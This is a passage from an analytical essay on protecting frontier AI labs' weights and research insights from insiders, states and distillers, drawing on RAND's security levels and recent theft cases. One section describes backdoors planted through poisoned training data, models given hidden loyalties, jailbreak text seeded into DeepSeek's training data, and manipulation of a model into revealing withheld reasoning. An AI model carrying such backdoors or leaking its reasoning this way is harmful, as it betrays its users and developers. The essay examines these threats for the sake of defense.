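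The repository's size and complexity may once have protected it a little, because a thief had to know where to look. AI agents can now search that much code quickly, and they can do the same with documents. According to a court filing that Reuters cited, Alfozan used an AI tool meant for OpenAI staff to look up which officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. An internal assistant that can read everything gives each employee access to the whole archive, so a company that restricts access to folders has to restrict the assistant's access too.

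OpenAI disputes part of this picture. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository doesn't contain all its code, critical details of its models, or their weights. An earlier report, SiliconANGLE (2025), gives this some support. It said in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted access to code, data and even conversations on important projects such as its o1 model, required fingerprint scans for sensitive labs, and blocked internet connections by default on internal systems. OpenAI's account and the picture above can both be true if the company protected a few projects very strictly and left the rest in the shared repository. In that case, the weights may be reasonably safe from a curious engineer, but ordinary code and the ideas in it are much less so.

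In August 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources, the senior executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security infrastructure. In November, OpenAI announced a further security sprint with outside researchers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). If the figure of a quarter is right, it counts against the claim that these controls take little effort. Setting permissions on a new repository takes minutes, but dividing one that has grown to hold thousands of projects can take a large team away from building products.

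An AI lab can have security controls that are well understood and ready to use, and still skip them to meet a release date. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". A separate dispute at OpenAI over the testing of its models fits that description. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees warned executives that security was inadequate, and the executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time.

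### What to do when someone resigns

Departure monitoring is a closer review of what an employee accessed and copied around the time they resign. It is easier to fund than access minimization because it covers only the few people leaving in any given week.

The first step is a look-back review on the day someone gives notice. The security team collects records of what that person downloaded, uploaded, printed or copied to other devices over the previous weeks, and asks about anything the job doesn't explain. At xAI, such a review on 28 July would have covered the alleged upload of 25 July even if it went back only one week. Li still had four days left at xAI, and OpenAI wasn't expecting him for another three weeks. xAI later found the upload in its security logs, even though Li had allegedly deleted the logs on his laptop, so it seems to have had the evidence it needed but checked it two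 weeks late.

Deciding how far back to look is harder. Ding did most of his copying at least eight months before he resigned in late December 2023. According to the federal indictment, he uploaded more files from Google's network at the start of that December. A ninety-day review would have covered the December uploads but missed most of his copying.

Next, the company decides when to close the person's accounts. Closing them as soon as someone resigns is safest, but it prevents a proper handover and treats everyone who leaves as a suspect, which may encourage people to copy what they want before giving notice. A compromise is to remove access to weights and sensitive code immediately and leave email and ordinary documents open until the last day. The company also has to cut off access that is easy to forget, such as access keys stored in scripts, shared passwords, and phones still logged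 in.

The company then collects its laptops and other devices, and should keep an exact copy of each disk as evidence before giving the machine to someone else. This can't retrieve a file that is already in a personal cloud account. xAI's contract required departing employees to give it access to their personal systems on reasonable request, so that it could check for leftover files. By its own account, xAI made no such request until after it found the upload.

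The exit interview comes last. Someone asks where the employee is going and what company material they still have, reminds them of their obligations, and gets a signature. Companies can easily rely too much on that signature. xAI wrote that Li's certificate led it to let him go "without any further investigation". The certificate was more useful later, when xAI could sue him for breaking it.

A refusal to cooperate doesn't prove much either. One finance executive reacted with hostility when xAI asked for a similar certificate, and xAI treated this as a sign of wrongdoing. The judge wasn't persuaded, writing that employees "may have many reasons for being hostile" to an employer they are leaving.

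### The line in Anthropic's policy and the EU code

Anthropic has had to decide on paper which thieves its security must stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to what a model can do. As the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* summarizes an earlier version, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction needed the ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects weights against theft by non-state attackers. (ASL-3 is Anthropic's own scale and doesn't correspond to RAND's SL3.)

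In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. A footnote in its *Activating ASL3 protections* excluded most nation-state threats and "sophisticated insider risk" from the standard. Until that month, the only insiders the policy excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

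"Sophisticated" here describes employees who have standing access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access, even if they aren't cunning and know nothing about hacking. Among employees, the 2025 standard therefore covered only those who had no route to the weights. Someone with a job like Li's, training the company's main model, would probably have fallen outside it. Anyone who thinks ambitious employees should come first would agree with Anthropic about deferring defenses against the hardest state attacks, but would want the exception for insiders removed.

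Anthropic left out states that specifically targeted the company, mainly because it expected tests to confirm that the model wouldn't add much to the harm they could already do. Whether it could stop them had little to do with the decision. This reasoning makes sense for a government with its own weapons program, but it doesn't address one that wants the weights to catch up in AI.

Anthropic still took steps against the people covered by the exception. It capped the rate at which data could leave its systems, aiming to make it very hard to remove weights unnoticed even after an attacker had broken in. The cap applies both to employees with full access and to foreign hackers. Anthropic also promised more work on sophisticated insiders.

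The EU took a different approach in the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI that the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter must set a security goal that names the attackers they mean to stop. The goal must cover insiders and outside attackers with no state behind them, plus any others the company expects, given what its models can do. Companies therefore have to include state services only if they expect attacks from them. OpenAI would find it hard to claim that it doesn't, because its spokesperson told Reuters that it is one of the most targeted organizations in the world and invests in protection against nation-states.

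### Planning for the thieves who get caught

The main objection to putting employees first is that the evidence comes from people who made mistakes. Li allegedly uploaded files from a work laptop while monitoring software recorded it. Ding pitched his company to investors in public. A trained agent would avoid both mistakes, and many of RAND's interviewees thought that most state attacks stay secret. A company that bases its defenses on known cases may be preparing for the least careful thieves.

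Supporters can answer that the list of known cases also misses careful employees who steal. An engineer who memorizes a training method and uses it in the next job leaves no log, and the old employer may never find out. The known cases therefore understate both kinds of theft, and probably understate state theft more, since intelligence services work harder at staying hidden. But nobody knows how much more, so a company can't base its budget on the difference.

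Their better answer is that minimizing access works without catching anyone, and it limits a foreign intelligence service as much as an employee. The OpenAI staff who complained about the shared repository were worried about foreign governments, but the remedy was the one a company would choose if it were worried only about its own engineers.

Departure monitoring begins when someone resigns, but an intelligence service with an agent inside an AI company would usually want that agent to stay. A recruited insider could therefore pass on files for years without triggering a look-back review. xAI found Li's alleged upload in a routine review of its logs, and a company could run that kind of review every week on everyone who can reach its most valuable code, without waiting for anyone to resign. It would then need more investigators, and the leading companies already have trouble hiring enough.

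## The view that state intelligence services should come first

An intelligence service can steal from an AI company without recruiting anyone who works there. It can break into a firm that writes the company's software, add malicious code to the next update, and wait for the company to install it. A weekly review of employees' downloads wouldn't detect the theft, because no employee would have done anything unusual. Partly for this reason, some people want AI companies to plan for attacks by states from the start, even though far more court cases involve employees.

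### A larger loss and a longer wait

Several of these people helped define the field. A 2024 RAND report warned that companies would need far more security than they were on course to build and should start investing at once. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the report's lead author, Nevo, has since proposed a national effort to reach the top of the scale. *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that AI companies were badly exposed to foreign spies and had little time to prepare. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit led by Thiergart and Philip Reiner, has brought together about a hundred specialists from AI companies, government and data center operators to work out how a company could reach SL5 and still do research.

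People who hold this view argue first that theft by a state would do more harm. An employee who takes a training method to a rival mainly hurts one company. A government with stolen weights could use the model for hacking, weapons research or further AI development, and a large state already has chips to run it on. Much of that harm would fall on people with no stake in the company, so a company that spends on security only what its own losses justify will spend too little.

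If a theft by a state would do a thousand times as much damage as a theft by an employee but is a hundred times less likely, its expected damage is still ten times as large. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones.) To set a budget, the company also has to ask how much damage its next million dollars would prevent, which could be a lot if spent on stopping employees and almost nothing if spent on stopping a state.

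The argument from time is stronger. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the Task Force's first draft of a standard, explain that a chip's security features must be in the design before the maker sends it to the factory. An AI company that asks for them a year late has to wait for a later chip, however much money it has by then. Shielded buildings and a vetted workforce also take years. A company can remove an employee's access to a folder the same day, although OpenAI's shared repository shows that this sort of work also gets harder with delay.

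The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. It is mainly concerned with companies whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself, because their models would then be most worth stealing. OpenAI has said it expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Companies on the default path will probably get that far before they reach SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

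RAND generally recommends finishing one security level before paying for the next, but says a company that needs to climb several levels within a few years should start early on whatever can't be hurried. The practical disagreement between people who put state intelligence services first and those who put the threat from employees first is therefore fairly narrow. Both groups would finish SL3, but they differ over whether to order the special chips and shielded rooms in the meantime.

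### What SL4 and SL5 require

RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights and asked experts how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with them against an average technology company. Eight were probably out of reach for criminals and ordinary insiders but feasible for states. A company that planned only for criminals and ordinary insiders would have no reason to defend against those eight.

The table gives the main requirements that RAND adds at each level.

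| Control | SL4 | SL5 | Main attack it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Weights on separate machines with a few defined connections | A network with no outside connections, or sealed devices that can't output weights | Hacking in from outside |
| Confidential computing | Weights decrypted only inside a protected part of the chip | Sealed devices hold the weights themselves; mathematical proofs that key hardware works correctly | A hacker or administrator who controls the server |
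| Interfaces | Simple, special-purpose hardware at every connection | Outside connections only where a live product needs them | Unreported software flaws |
| Emanations | No untrusted devices in the room, no view through windows | Added noise and delays; answer times that don't depend on the weights | Reading keys from radio, sound, power use or timing |
| Guarding | Nobody enters alone or in a pair without further approval | Armed guards; nobody works alone; equipment inspected about weekly | Break-ins and planted devices |
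| People | Screening modeled on the US program for nuclear weapons staff; vetting of investors | Bodyguards and counterintelligence support for people with sensitive access | Bribery, extortion and placed candidates |
| Independent layers | Four | Eight | Flaws nobody has found yet |

An isolated network keeps out a hacker who depends on the internet. The Task Force's draft cuts off a company's whole development network from the outside and keeps the weights in smaller "weight enclaves" within it. Researchers can't write and run code directly in an enclave. They have to test it and have it signed first, and an egress limit caps how much data can leave. A fully isolated model can't answer customers, so isolation is expensive for a company that sells its models online. RAND's solution is a sealed device that holds the weights and answers questions but has no way to release the weights. In 2024,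 RAND knew of no existing version.

Network isolation also fails. One expert told RAND that unintended connections on classified networks happened about 300 times a year. The security firm ESET counted 17 families of malware that got into isolated networks on USB drives over a 15-year period.

Confidential computing protects weights while a model is running. Ordinary encryption protects stored weights, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them, and whoever controls the server can copy them at that moment. With confidential computing, the chip creates a key inside a protected area, and the key never leaves it. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only inside that area, after checking that the code requesting them is approved. Only the model's answers come out, so a hacker who controls the rest of the server sees the weights only in encrypted form.

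Current chips fall short of this. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor to keep other software out of their memory, and that commercial chips aren't designed to resist physical attacks. Current designs also don't prevent an attacker from combining approved operations that leak the weights only when used together.

Interfaces to the weights have to be restricted because anyone who can run arbitrary code on the weights can copy them, even one number at a time. At SL3, most staff already have to use software that limits what they can ask for. At SL4, RAND doesn't rely on software or general-purpose hardware to enforce the limit, but on a device with very few functions. Such a device has fewer flaws to exploit, which is important against a service with a stock of vulnerabilities nobody else knows about. Changes to the interface code also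 have to wait at least 24 hours for review, so a hacker who had taken over several employees' accounts couldn't propose and approve a change overnight.

Computers give off radio waves and sound, and their power use varies with what they are calculating. Shielding is meant to stop spies from using these signals to steal data. A spy could hardly collect terabytes of weights this way, but could collect the tiny key that decrypts them. RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with about $3,000 of equipment. The Task Force's draft calls for windowless, shielded rooms with filtered power, and for server racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. It also bans microphones, cameras and wireless devices from these rooms. The ban would have covered the OpenAI conference room where Alfozan allegedly hid a recorder only if OpenAI had applied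 it to executive meeting rooms as well as rooms that hold weights.

Guards are needed because encryption doesn't protect against someone who can touch the machine. An intruder can plant a device that waits for an authorized user to type a password. RAND found a USB cable on sale for $180 that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. The draft requires everyone to enter through a pair of interlocking doors that admits one person at a time, and at least two cleared people to be inside.

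Private companies fall furthest short of governments in vetting. The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a private version of the SF-86, the questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances. The company also interviews people in the two most sensitive levels and their references, and it screens everyone again every 13 to 18 months. People in the higher levels must report foreign contacts and travel. One aim is to catch candidates whom a foreign service has trained and placed. RAND's experts estimated that a top-priority state operation has a better than 80 percent chance of placing someone at an average technology company, compared with 20 percent or less for criminals.

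Thiergart and colleagues concede that companies may need the government's help with vetting, since private firms can't legally see much of what a clearance investigator sees. But in the 2025 talk Thiergart called US clearances too slow for the industry, which also depends heavily on researchers who aren't American citizens. Hackers based in China stole tens of millions of records from the SF-86, the US clearance questionnaire, from the Office of Personnel Management. A company that collects the same information about its researchers risks a similar theft, which would help foreign intelligence recruiters target them.

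Finally, RAND wants several layers of defense, each strong enough to hold if all the others fail. If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of beating each layer, two layers (the SL3 requirement) leave a 25 percent chance of getting through, four leave about 6 percent, and eight leave 0.4 percent. Real layers won't all be equally strong, and the chances multiply this way only if beating one layer doesn't help with the next.

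### Suppliers

Eight layers of security protect a lab much less if the same supplier made three of them. The SolarWinds hack, which came to light in 2020, illustrates how many organizations a single compromised supplier can expose. Hackers tampered with updates to a network-management product, and customers installed them. The victims included Microsoft, Intel, Cisco, the Pentagon and the US agency that advises other organizations on cybersecurity.

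An intelligence service could use the same attack on a firm that makes a tool for monitoring AI servers. The firm would sign the tampered release as usual, two administrators at the AI company would check the signature and approve the installation, and the new code would run with every permission the old tool had. If the tool could read the servers' memory, the intelligence service now could too. The company could lose its weights this way even if all its controls on staff worked, because the attack doesn't require a dishonest administrator, a vetting mistake, or an employee who opens forbidden files or plans to resign. An egress limit might still stop the theft, unless the service had also compromised the maker of the equipment that enforces the limit.

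Chips are the hardest part to check. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses all the other security. They want each chip to carry a secret identity from the factory, so that users can verify the chip and its firmware before sending it sensitive data. They also want buyers to test a sample of chips on delivery and inspect critical hardware with methods such as X-rays. Sampling works well for a fault that every chip shares, but badly against a targeted attack. If an intelligence service altered ten chips in a delivery of 100,000, a buyer who examined 500 at random would have about a 5 percent chance of finding one.

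Firmware, the software built into a device, starts before the operating system and can hide from it. RAND wants companies at SL4 to have the source code behind all their hardware audited, and says the gaps are especially large for network cards and AI chips. Machines can also reject firmware that lacks a valid signature, but an attacker who steals the signing key can get past this check. According to RAND, attackers have used signing keys stolen from Microsoft in hundreds of pieces of malware.

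Servers and network equipment come from many factories, and a buyer may not know who really owns the manufacturer. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and read the secrets of dozens of countries for decades. The draft proposes putting two encryption devices from different manufacturers in a row on every link between sites, so that a backdoor in one isn't enough. An AI company can't do the same with its main chips, because so few firms make them. Ordinary building equipment needs attention too, since the hackers who took the financial details of 110 million customers of the retailer Target got in through its heating and air-conditioning system.

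Software packages are probably the largest opening for attackers. Much of a typical company's code comes from outside, and each package brings in others. In 2024, developers discovered a backdoor in a widely used Linux tool for remote login. At SL4, a company runs only approved programs and requires evidence, under a standard called SLSA, of how each one was built. This evidence can show that nobody swapped the program after its developer wrote it, but not that the developer was honest. It also doesn't automatically cover the other packages the program needs. RAND thinks popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict review because they depend on so many other packages. At SL5, a company writes its own software or gets it from an exceptionally trustworthy source, which would mean giving up much of what AI researchers use every day.

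Contractors are a risk because they hold passwords to their clients' systems. The hackers who took the SF-86 records got in with a credential stolen from a subcontractor. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that an unauthorized group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April, on the day of its limited release. (The group could use the model, which isn't the same as copying its weights.) SL3 already requires any supplier that could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the company itself. The Task Force wants contracts to extend that requirement to the suppliers' own suppliers, several steps removed, because a breach can spread from one company to the next. In 2022, hackers entered the identity-management firm Okta through one of its vendors and could then reach 366 of Okta's customers.

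Data center operators have the most direct access, since their technicians can touch the machines. RAND says SL4 needs at least a separate room for the AI company's hardware, and suspects that standard cloud services can't meet the requirements. Confidential computing should let a company rely less on the operator, but the commercial versions aren't designed to protect against physical attacks, which are the attacks an operator's technicians are best placed to carry out.

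The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear program combined several of these routes. The Natanz site was isolated from the internet. According to press reports that RAND cites, the attackers set up front companies and hacked five suppliers so that one mechanic could carry the malware in on a USB drive.

### Changing a model instead of stealing it

Stuxnet was meant to break machines, and an intelligence service might want to do the same to a rival's AI. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish between making a model worse and making it work for the attacker. Ordinary performance tests would probably reveal a weaker model, but a model that serves the attacker is harder to spot. For example, it might leave small security holes in code it writes for US government contractors and write sound code for everyone else. A more ambitious attacker could try to give a model a lasting secret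 loyalty, so that it looked for ways to help the attacker without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne thought in 2026 that models weren't yet capable of this but might be soon.

The attacker may not need to get into the company, because AI companies collect training data from public websites. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get around the model's safety rules. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers, who planted backdoors in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters with only 250 malicious documents. The number needed hardly changed with model size. Kimi K3 is about two hundred times larger than the largest model in that experiment, so the result may not carry over, but there's no obvious reason a state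 would find it difficult to plant 250 documents.

Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until software has screened it for attacks, and having people review what the software flags. They admit that even the best screening available isn't good enough against a sophisticated attacker. Securing access to the training systems would still help, because it would keep an intruder from learning which documents the company's filters let through.

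Tampering strengthens the argument for putting states first. A state can gain a great deal from quietly damaging a model. An ambitious employee can take a stolen file to a new job but has little to gain from sabotage, except perhaps revenge. Thiergart has argued that China would still have much to gain from sabotage even if it caught up with American companies and no longer needed their weights. Once AI does most AI research, a few weeks of sabotage might permanently end a country's lead. Nobody knows if progress will be that fast. If it is, a company that has protected its weights only from copying will still be exposed to sabotage.

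### How far along the companies are

All the public estimates put the leading companies around SL3, and none includes a score for each control. Thiergart's estimate in May 2025 was a personal guess, and companies don't publish their level. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly SL3 a year later. Accounts of the December 2026 rating in the Financial Times differ slightly. Faisal puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below it. The difference matters because level three is the one meant to stop employees.

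Past incidents suggest that "roughly SL3" may be generous. Besides the contractor's access to Mythos Preview, the essay describes two mistakes at Anthropic in March 2026 that leaked information without an attacker. A badly configured publishing system revealed the model early, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. But Anthropic already had some controls from higher up the scale. By February it allowed only approved programs to run on some systems, which is an SL4 measure. It also limited outgoing data, though through the network and not in hardware as SL4 requires. When a company's security is uneven like this, a spy will look for the weaker areas.

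The target is also unfinished. The March 2026 draft covers only measures that take years to prepare and leaves most ordinary high-security controls for later versions. The web edition of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), updated on 4 June, lists 43 controls. Its acknowledgments include security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic among the contributors, though that doesn't mean they endorse all of it or that their companies have promised to adopt it.

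Some open questions could change the design. For example, Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attack by a state, even with two encryption devices in a row. The draft requires companies to carry large transfers between weight enclaves on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues are looking for a better way. Without one, training a single model across several data centers may be impractical.

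### If no defense is certain to hold

RAND's experts disagreed most about the highest security levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Some good evidence supports the pessimists. American intelligence agencies have lost their own secret hacking tools despite clearances, guards and isolated networks, and an AI company whose staff like to publish seems unlikely to do better.

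Supporters of strong security mostly accept this, but answer that an imperfect defense can still be useful. Thiergart said in 2025 that the industry was about three years late but could certainly make attacks much more expensive. For example, under RAND's grades, a company that reaches SL4 forces a leading cyber power to use one of its few OC5 operations, along with rare tools it may have wanted for something else.

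How much this deters a state depends on how badly it wants the model. A service choosing between fifty technology companies may well move on to an easier one. A government that thinks AI will decide the balance of power will pay, because RAND's upper figure of $1 billion for an OC5 operation is small compared with what it would expect to gain. Against that government, delaying the theft helps more than making it expensive, because a model that stays near the front for a year will be old if stealing it takes two.

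Companies may also be unwilling to accept these measures. Researchers would lose direct access to the weights and many of their usual tools, and would do much of their work in windowless rooms. The draft does allow secure offices in cities such as San Francisco because, as Thiergart pointed out, few engineers want to move to the desert. A company might build something weaker and call it SL5, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

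*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that companies first give SL4 protection to the internal models that are riskier than anything they sell, such as versions without safety training. Few people need those models and no customer is waiting for them, so isolating them would cost less, and the company could learn what goes wrong before extending the protection to other models. This seems better than waiting until a company is willing to rebuild everything at once, but it would leave the main commercial models, which are also worth stealing, at SL3 for some time.

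Delay does less to protect algorithmic insights. They stay useful for longer than any one model, and a researcher can carry them out of a shielded room by memorizing them.

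## The view that defenses should follow the asset, whoever the thief is

A company often learns late, or never, why someone stole from it. More than two years after Ding's indictment, the judge still hadn't accepted the prosecutors' account of whom he was stealing for, and nobody has publicly established what Alfozan wanted, if he did plant the recorder. A security team has to act on the day the files move, when it has little more than a log entry. Some people conclude that companies should think less about thieves and instead list what they must not lose, work out how each item could leave, and close those routes.

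A company can inspect its assets and the routes by which they could be stolen, but not people's intentions. Different thieves also use the same routes. Ding uploaded documents to a personal cloud account, Li allegedly did something similar, and a recruited insider might well do the same. Blocking those uploads makes all three thefts harder, even if the company was worried about only one.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues come closest to developing this view fully. They count an employee who is allowed to read a document but passes it to an outsider as taking it without authorization, just like a hacker. They ask what it would take to protect a given insight against an attacker of a given strength, regardless of the attacker's motive or nationality.

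### Twenty experts

Before a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, the study's twenty experts filled in worksheets on which attacks were feasible and which defenses would work. Ten came to the workshop and ten took part remotely in their own time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. They turned the yes-or-no ratings into a five-point scale, compared the attackers' scores with the defenders', and adjusted any security level that looked too weak or too strong.

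The study is best read as the considered opinion of a small group of security specialists. Only one of the twenty people had expertise in AI research, although researchers would have to follow the resulting rules. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the appendix doesn't contain any, so outsiders can't tell how close the votes were.

### Forty-four ways to lose an idea

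The experts' ratings covered 44 attack routes in nine categories. Thirty-eight come from RAND's 2024 report on weights, and six are new:

- former employees who take what they know to another organization
- conversations in which someone draws secrets out of an employee who doesn't realize it
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hidden cameras and microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
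- poisoned training data that makes a model leak secrets later

Only the last of these needs any technical skill with AI, and most need no hacking. They matter little for weights, because terabytes of numbers can't be passed on in conversation. In a 2016 experiment that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, hired testers tried to collect sensitive information at 46 companies just by looking around. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, about half the time within fifteen minutes.

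The entry on hidden microphones describes devices in conference rooms that record research reviews and debugging sessions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published it in July 2026, about ten weeks before OpenAI staff found a recorder behind a television. Their example of a risk from former employees is an unnamed engineer whose details match Ding's. They could classify his case without deciding whether he stole for himself or for China.

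The experts rated human routes, and mistakes by the defender's own staff, as highly feasible for attackers of every grade. Even amateurs (OC1) could use exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees, deception, and tampered open-source software. Tampering with hardware was much harder for the two lowest grades. But the finding can't apply equally to every human route. A stranger can buy a conference ticket and get a talkative researcher to explain something, while training a candidate and placing them in a job takes an organization that can wait years.

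A company should fix a leaked password first, whether it fears an amateur or an intelligence service, because either could use it. The case for ignoring the thief's identity is weaker for attacks that only a state can carry out, because defending against them is expensive and may be unnecessary if no state is interested.

### Five levels for insights

RAND's insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, follow the same pattern as its levels for weights. Compartmentalization starts at ISL2 and gets stricter at higher levels.

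Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who helps choose training data. Another team has a secret recipe for training models with much less computing power, and Dr. Chen needs to know how well it works with different kinds of data. At a company with no protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read. The table shows what happens at each level of protection.

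| Level | Some of what the company adds | What happens when Dr. Chen asks |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring on important computers; test models off the open internet | She opens the other team's repository and reads the full recipe |
| ISL2 | Sharing by need; encrypted devices; a formal exit procedure | Her manager asks the other team's lead, who sends a summary |
| ISL3 | Codenamed compartments; sensitivity labels; data-loss prevention | A colleague with access writes a summary without the techniques; software logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between the two teams |
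| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; isolated networks | Two people must approve; her copy carries a unique marker, and export restrictions follow anything she writes from it |
| ISL5 | One top compartment per person; government-style clearances; no remote work | She doesn't know who works on the recipe; an office passes on her request, and two people bring the summary over on a drive |

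From ISL2 upward, Dr. Chen gets a summary. The higher levels mainly change what a thief could reach through her. At ISL1, anyone who steals her password can read the recipe. At ISL2, they can't, as long as managers have been careful about sharing. At ISL3, software enforces the boundary and monitors for people who request material from many compartments. At ISL4, a hacker who controls every server on Dr. Chen's team can't read the other team's files, because those files are encrypted with different keys. At ISL5, no network connects the two teams.

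The company decides where to draw the boundaries between compartments, and might separate new model designs from methods of processing training data, or current products from future research. A thief who wants everything then has to get into each compartment. Suppose an intelligence service had an 80 percent chance of placing an agent in each of six compartments, close to what RAND's experts estimated for a single company. If the attempts were independent, it would have about a 26 percent chance of getting into all six. But a service can try again, and it may only want the compartment that holds the best idea.

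Compartments can also keep researchers from making discoveries. In Dr. Chen's case, the summary covers only the question she thought to ask. If she had read the whole recipe, she might have noticed something about the data that neither team had considered. A company has no way to count such missed discoveries, though it can count the hours researchers spend waiting for approvals.

### From ISL3 to ISL4

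At ISL3, researchers couldn't use their own laptops or plug in USB drives, and they would lock away their notes at night. New employees in sensitive roles would go through background checks, and software would flag departures from each person's normal behavior. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare these measures with what defense contractors already do.

Working under ISL4 is closer to working on a secret government program. Staff leave their phones outside secure areas, which have no Wi-Fi, and guards may search their bags and clothing on the way out. Staff can work remotely only from a few approved offices. Researchers need permission to travel abroad, and those with the most sensitive access have to report relationships that could expose them to pressure. The company reviews their papers and blog posts. Its security team also combines records of building entries, trips, unusual meetings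 and the content of messages to look for signs of trouble. People in powerful positions must take vacations, partly so that a stand-in can notice anything odd.

These defenses are all designed to counter a state's routine operations. ISL5 covers its top-priority operations, and might require some researchers to live on site.

The experts disagreed about the physical measures. Some with cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that shielded and soundproofed rooms were necessary or worth the money, while most with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against states. Each group may have been picturing the thieves it had dealt with during its career. If so, even specialists who set out to focus on the routes a theft could take found it hard to set aside their assumptions about the thief.

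### One level for weights, another for insights

Weights are easier to confine than training recipes. From the second weight level up, RAND wants weights kept only on servers, which rules out any attack that relies on finding them on a laptop. No such rule would work for a training recipe, because it can exist in several forms at once and a thief needs only one of them. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't assign particular controls to particular kinds of insight. They also see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Someone could have given that mechanism away in a casual conversation at a party.

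High security for insights is also harder on staff than high security for weights, because it restricts what people can say, where they can work and whom they can meet. Protecting weights restricts access to certain machines, which many employees would barely notice.

A company may therefore choose different security levels for its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for SL4 for its weights but stays at ISL2 for its insights because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. The lower level for insights could also make sense if the company's methods will soon be out of date, or if outsiders could work them out from the finished product. Once the first reasoning model was on sale, for example, competitors could see from using it that it helped to have a model work through a problem before answering, so keeping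 that basic idea secret was worth much less.

However, ISL2, like SL2, isn't designed to stop insiders. A company that stops at ISL2 accepts a fairly high risk that someone like Ding will steal its methods. Protecting methods more strongly than weights makes little sense, because someone who steals the weights can learn some of the methods used to make them. RAND's insight levels build on the weight levels for that reason, so a company at ISL4 also needs strong protection for its weights.

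### Copying a model by asking it questions

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without an insider or a break-in by signing up as a customer, asking the model a very large number of questions, and training its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and according to Computer Weekly, AI companies routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. OpenAI calls it adversarial distillation when someone does it to another company's model without permission. Rules about which employees can open which folders don't prevent it, because the copier works through a customer account and never gets the original weights.

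OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to obtain a model's reasoning, the record of how it works through a task, which OpenAI partly withholds from users. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing that reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases.

The distillation attack on OpenAI began at a low level on 1 July, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each. By 28 July, when it stopped the campaign, there were 15,000 suspicious users. Many ordinary users send more than four prompts, so a cap on each account's usage would not have caught the attackers, and OpenAI had to find the pattern across thousands of accounts.

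OpenAI said that people working for Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, were responsible for a "core cluster" of the activity. It wasn't sure that all of the activity was connected, and it published no evidence for the attribution. Its response is probably the best recent example of defending an asset without first identifying the thief. OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up process, expanded its monitoring and fixed the flaw, and Johnson reports that it also shared information with an AI industry group. The fix works whether the next person to try the method is a competitor, a spy or a student.

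Other campaigns show how hard it is to close this route permanently. In February, Anthropic said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. In late June, Anthropic accused another Chinese company, Alibaba, of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models, according to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce has rejected the US government's accusations, calling distillation a neutral and widely used technique.

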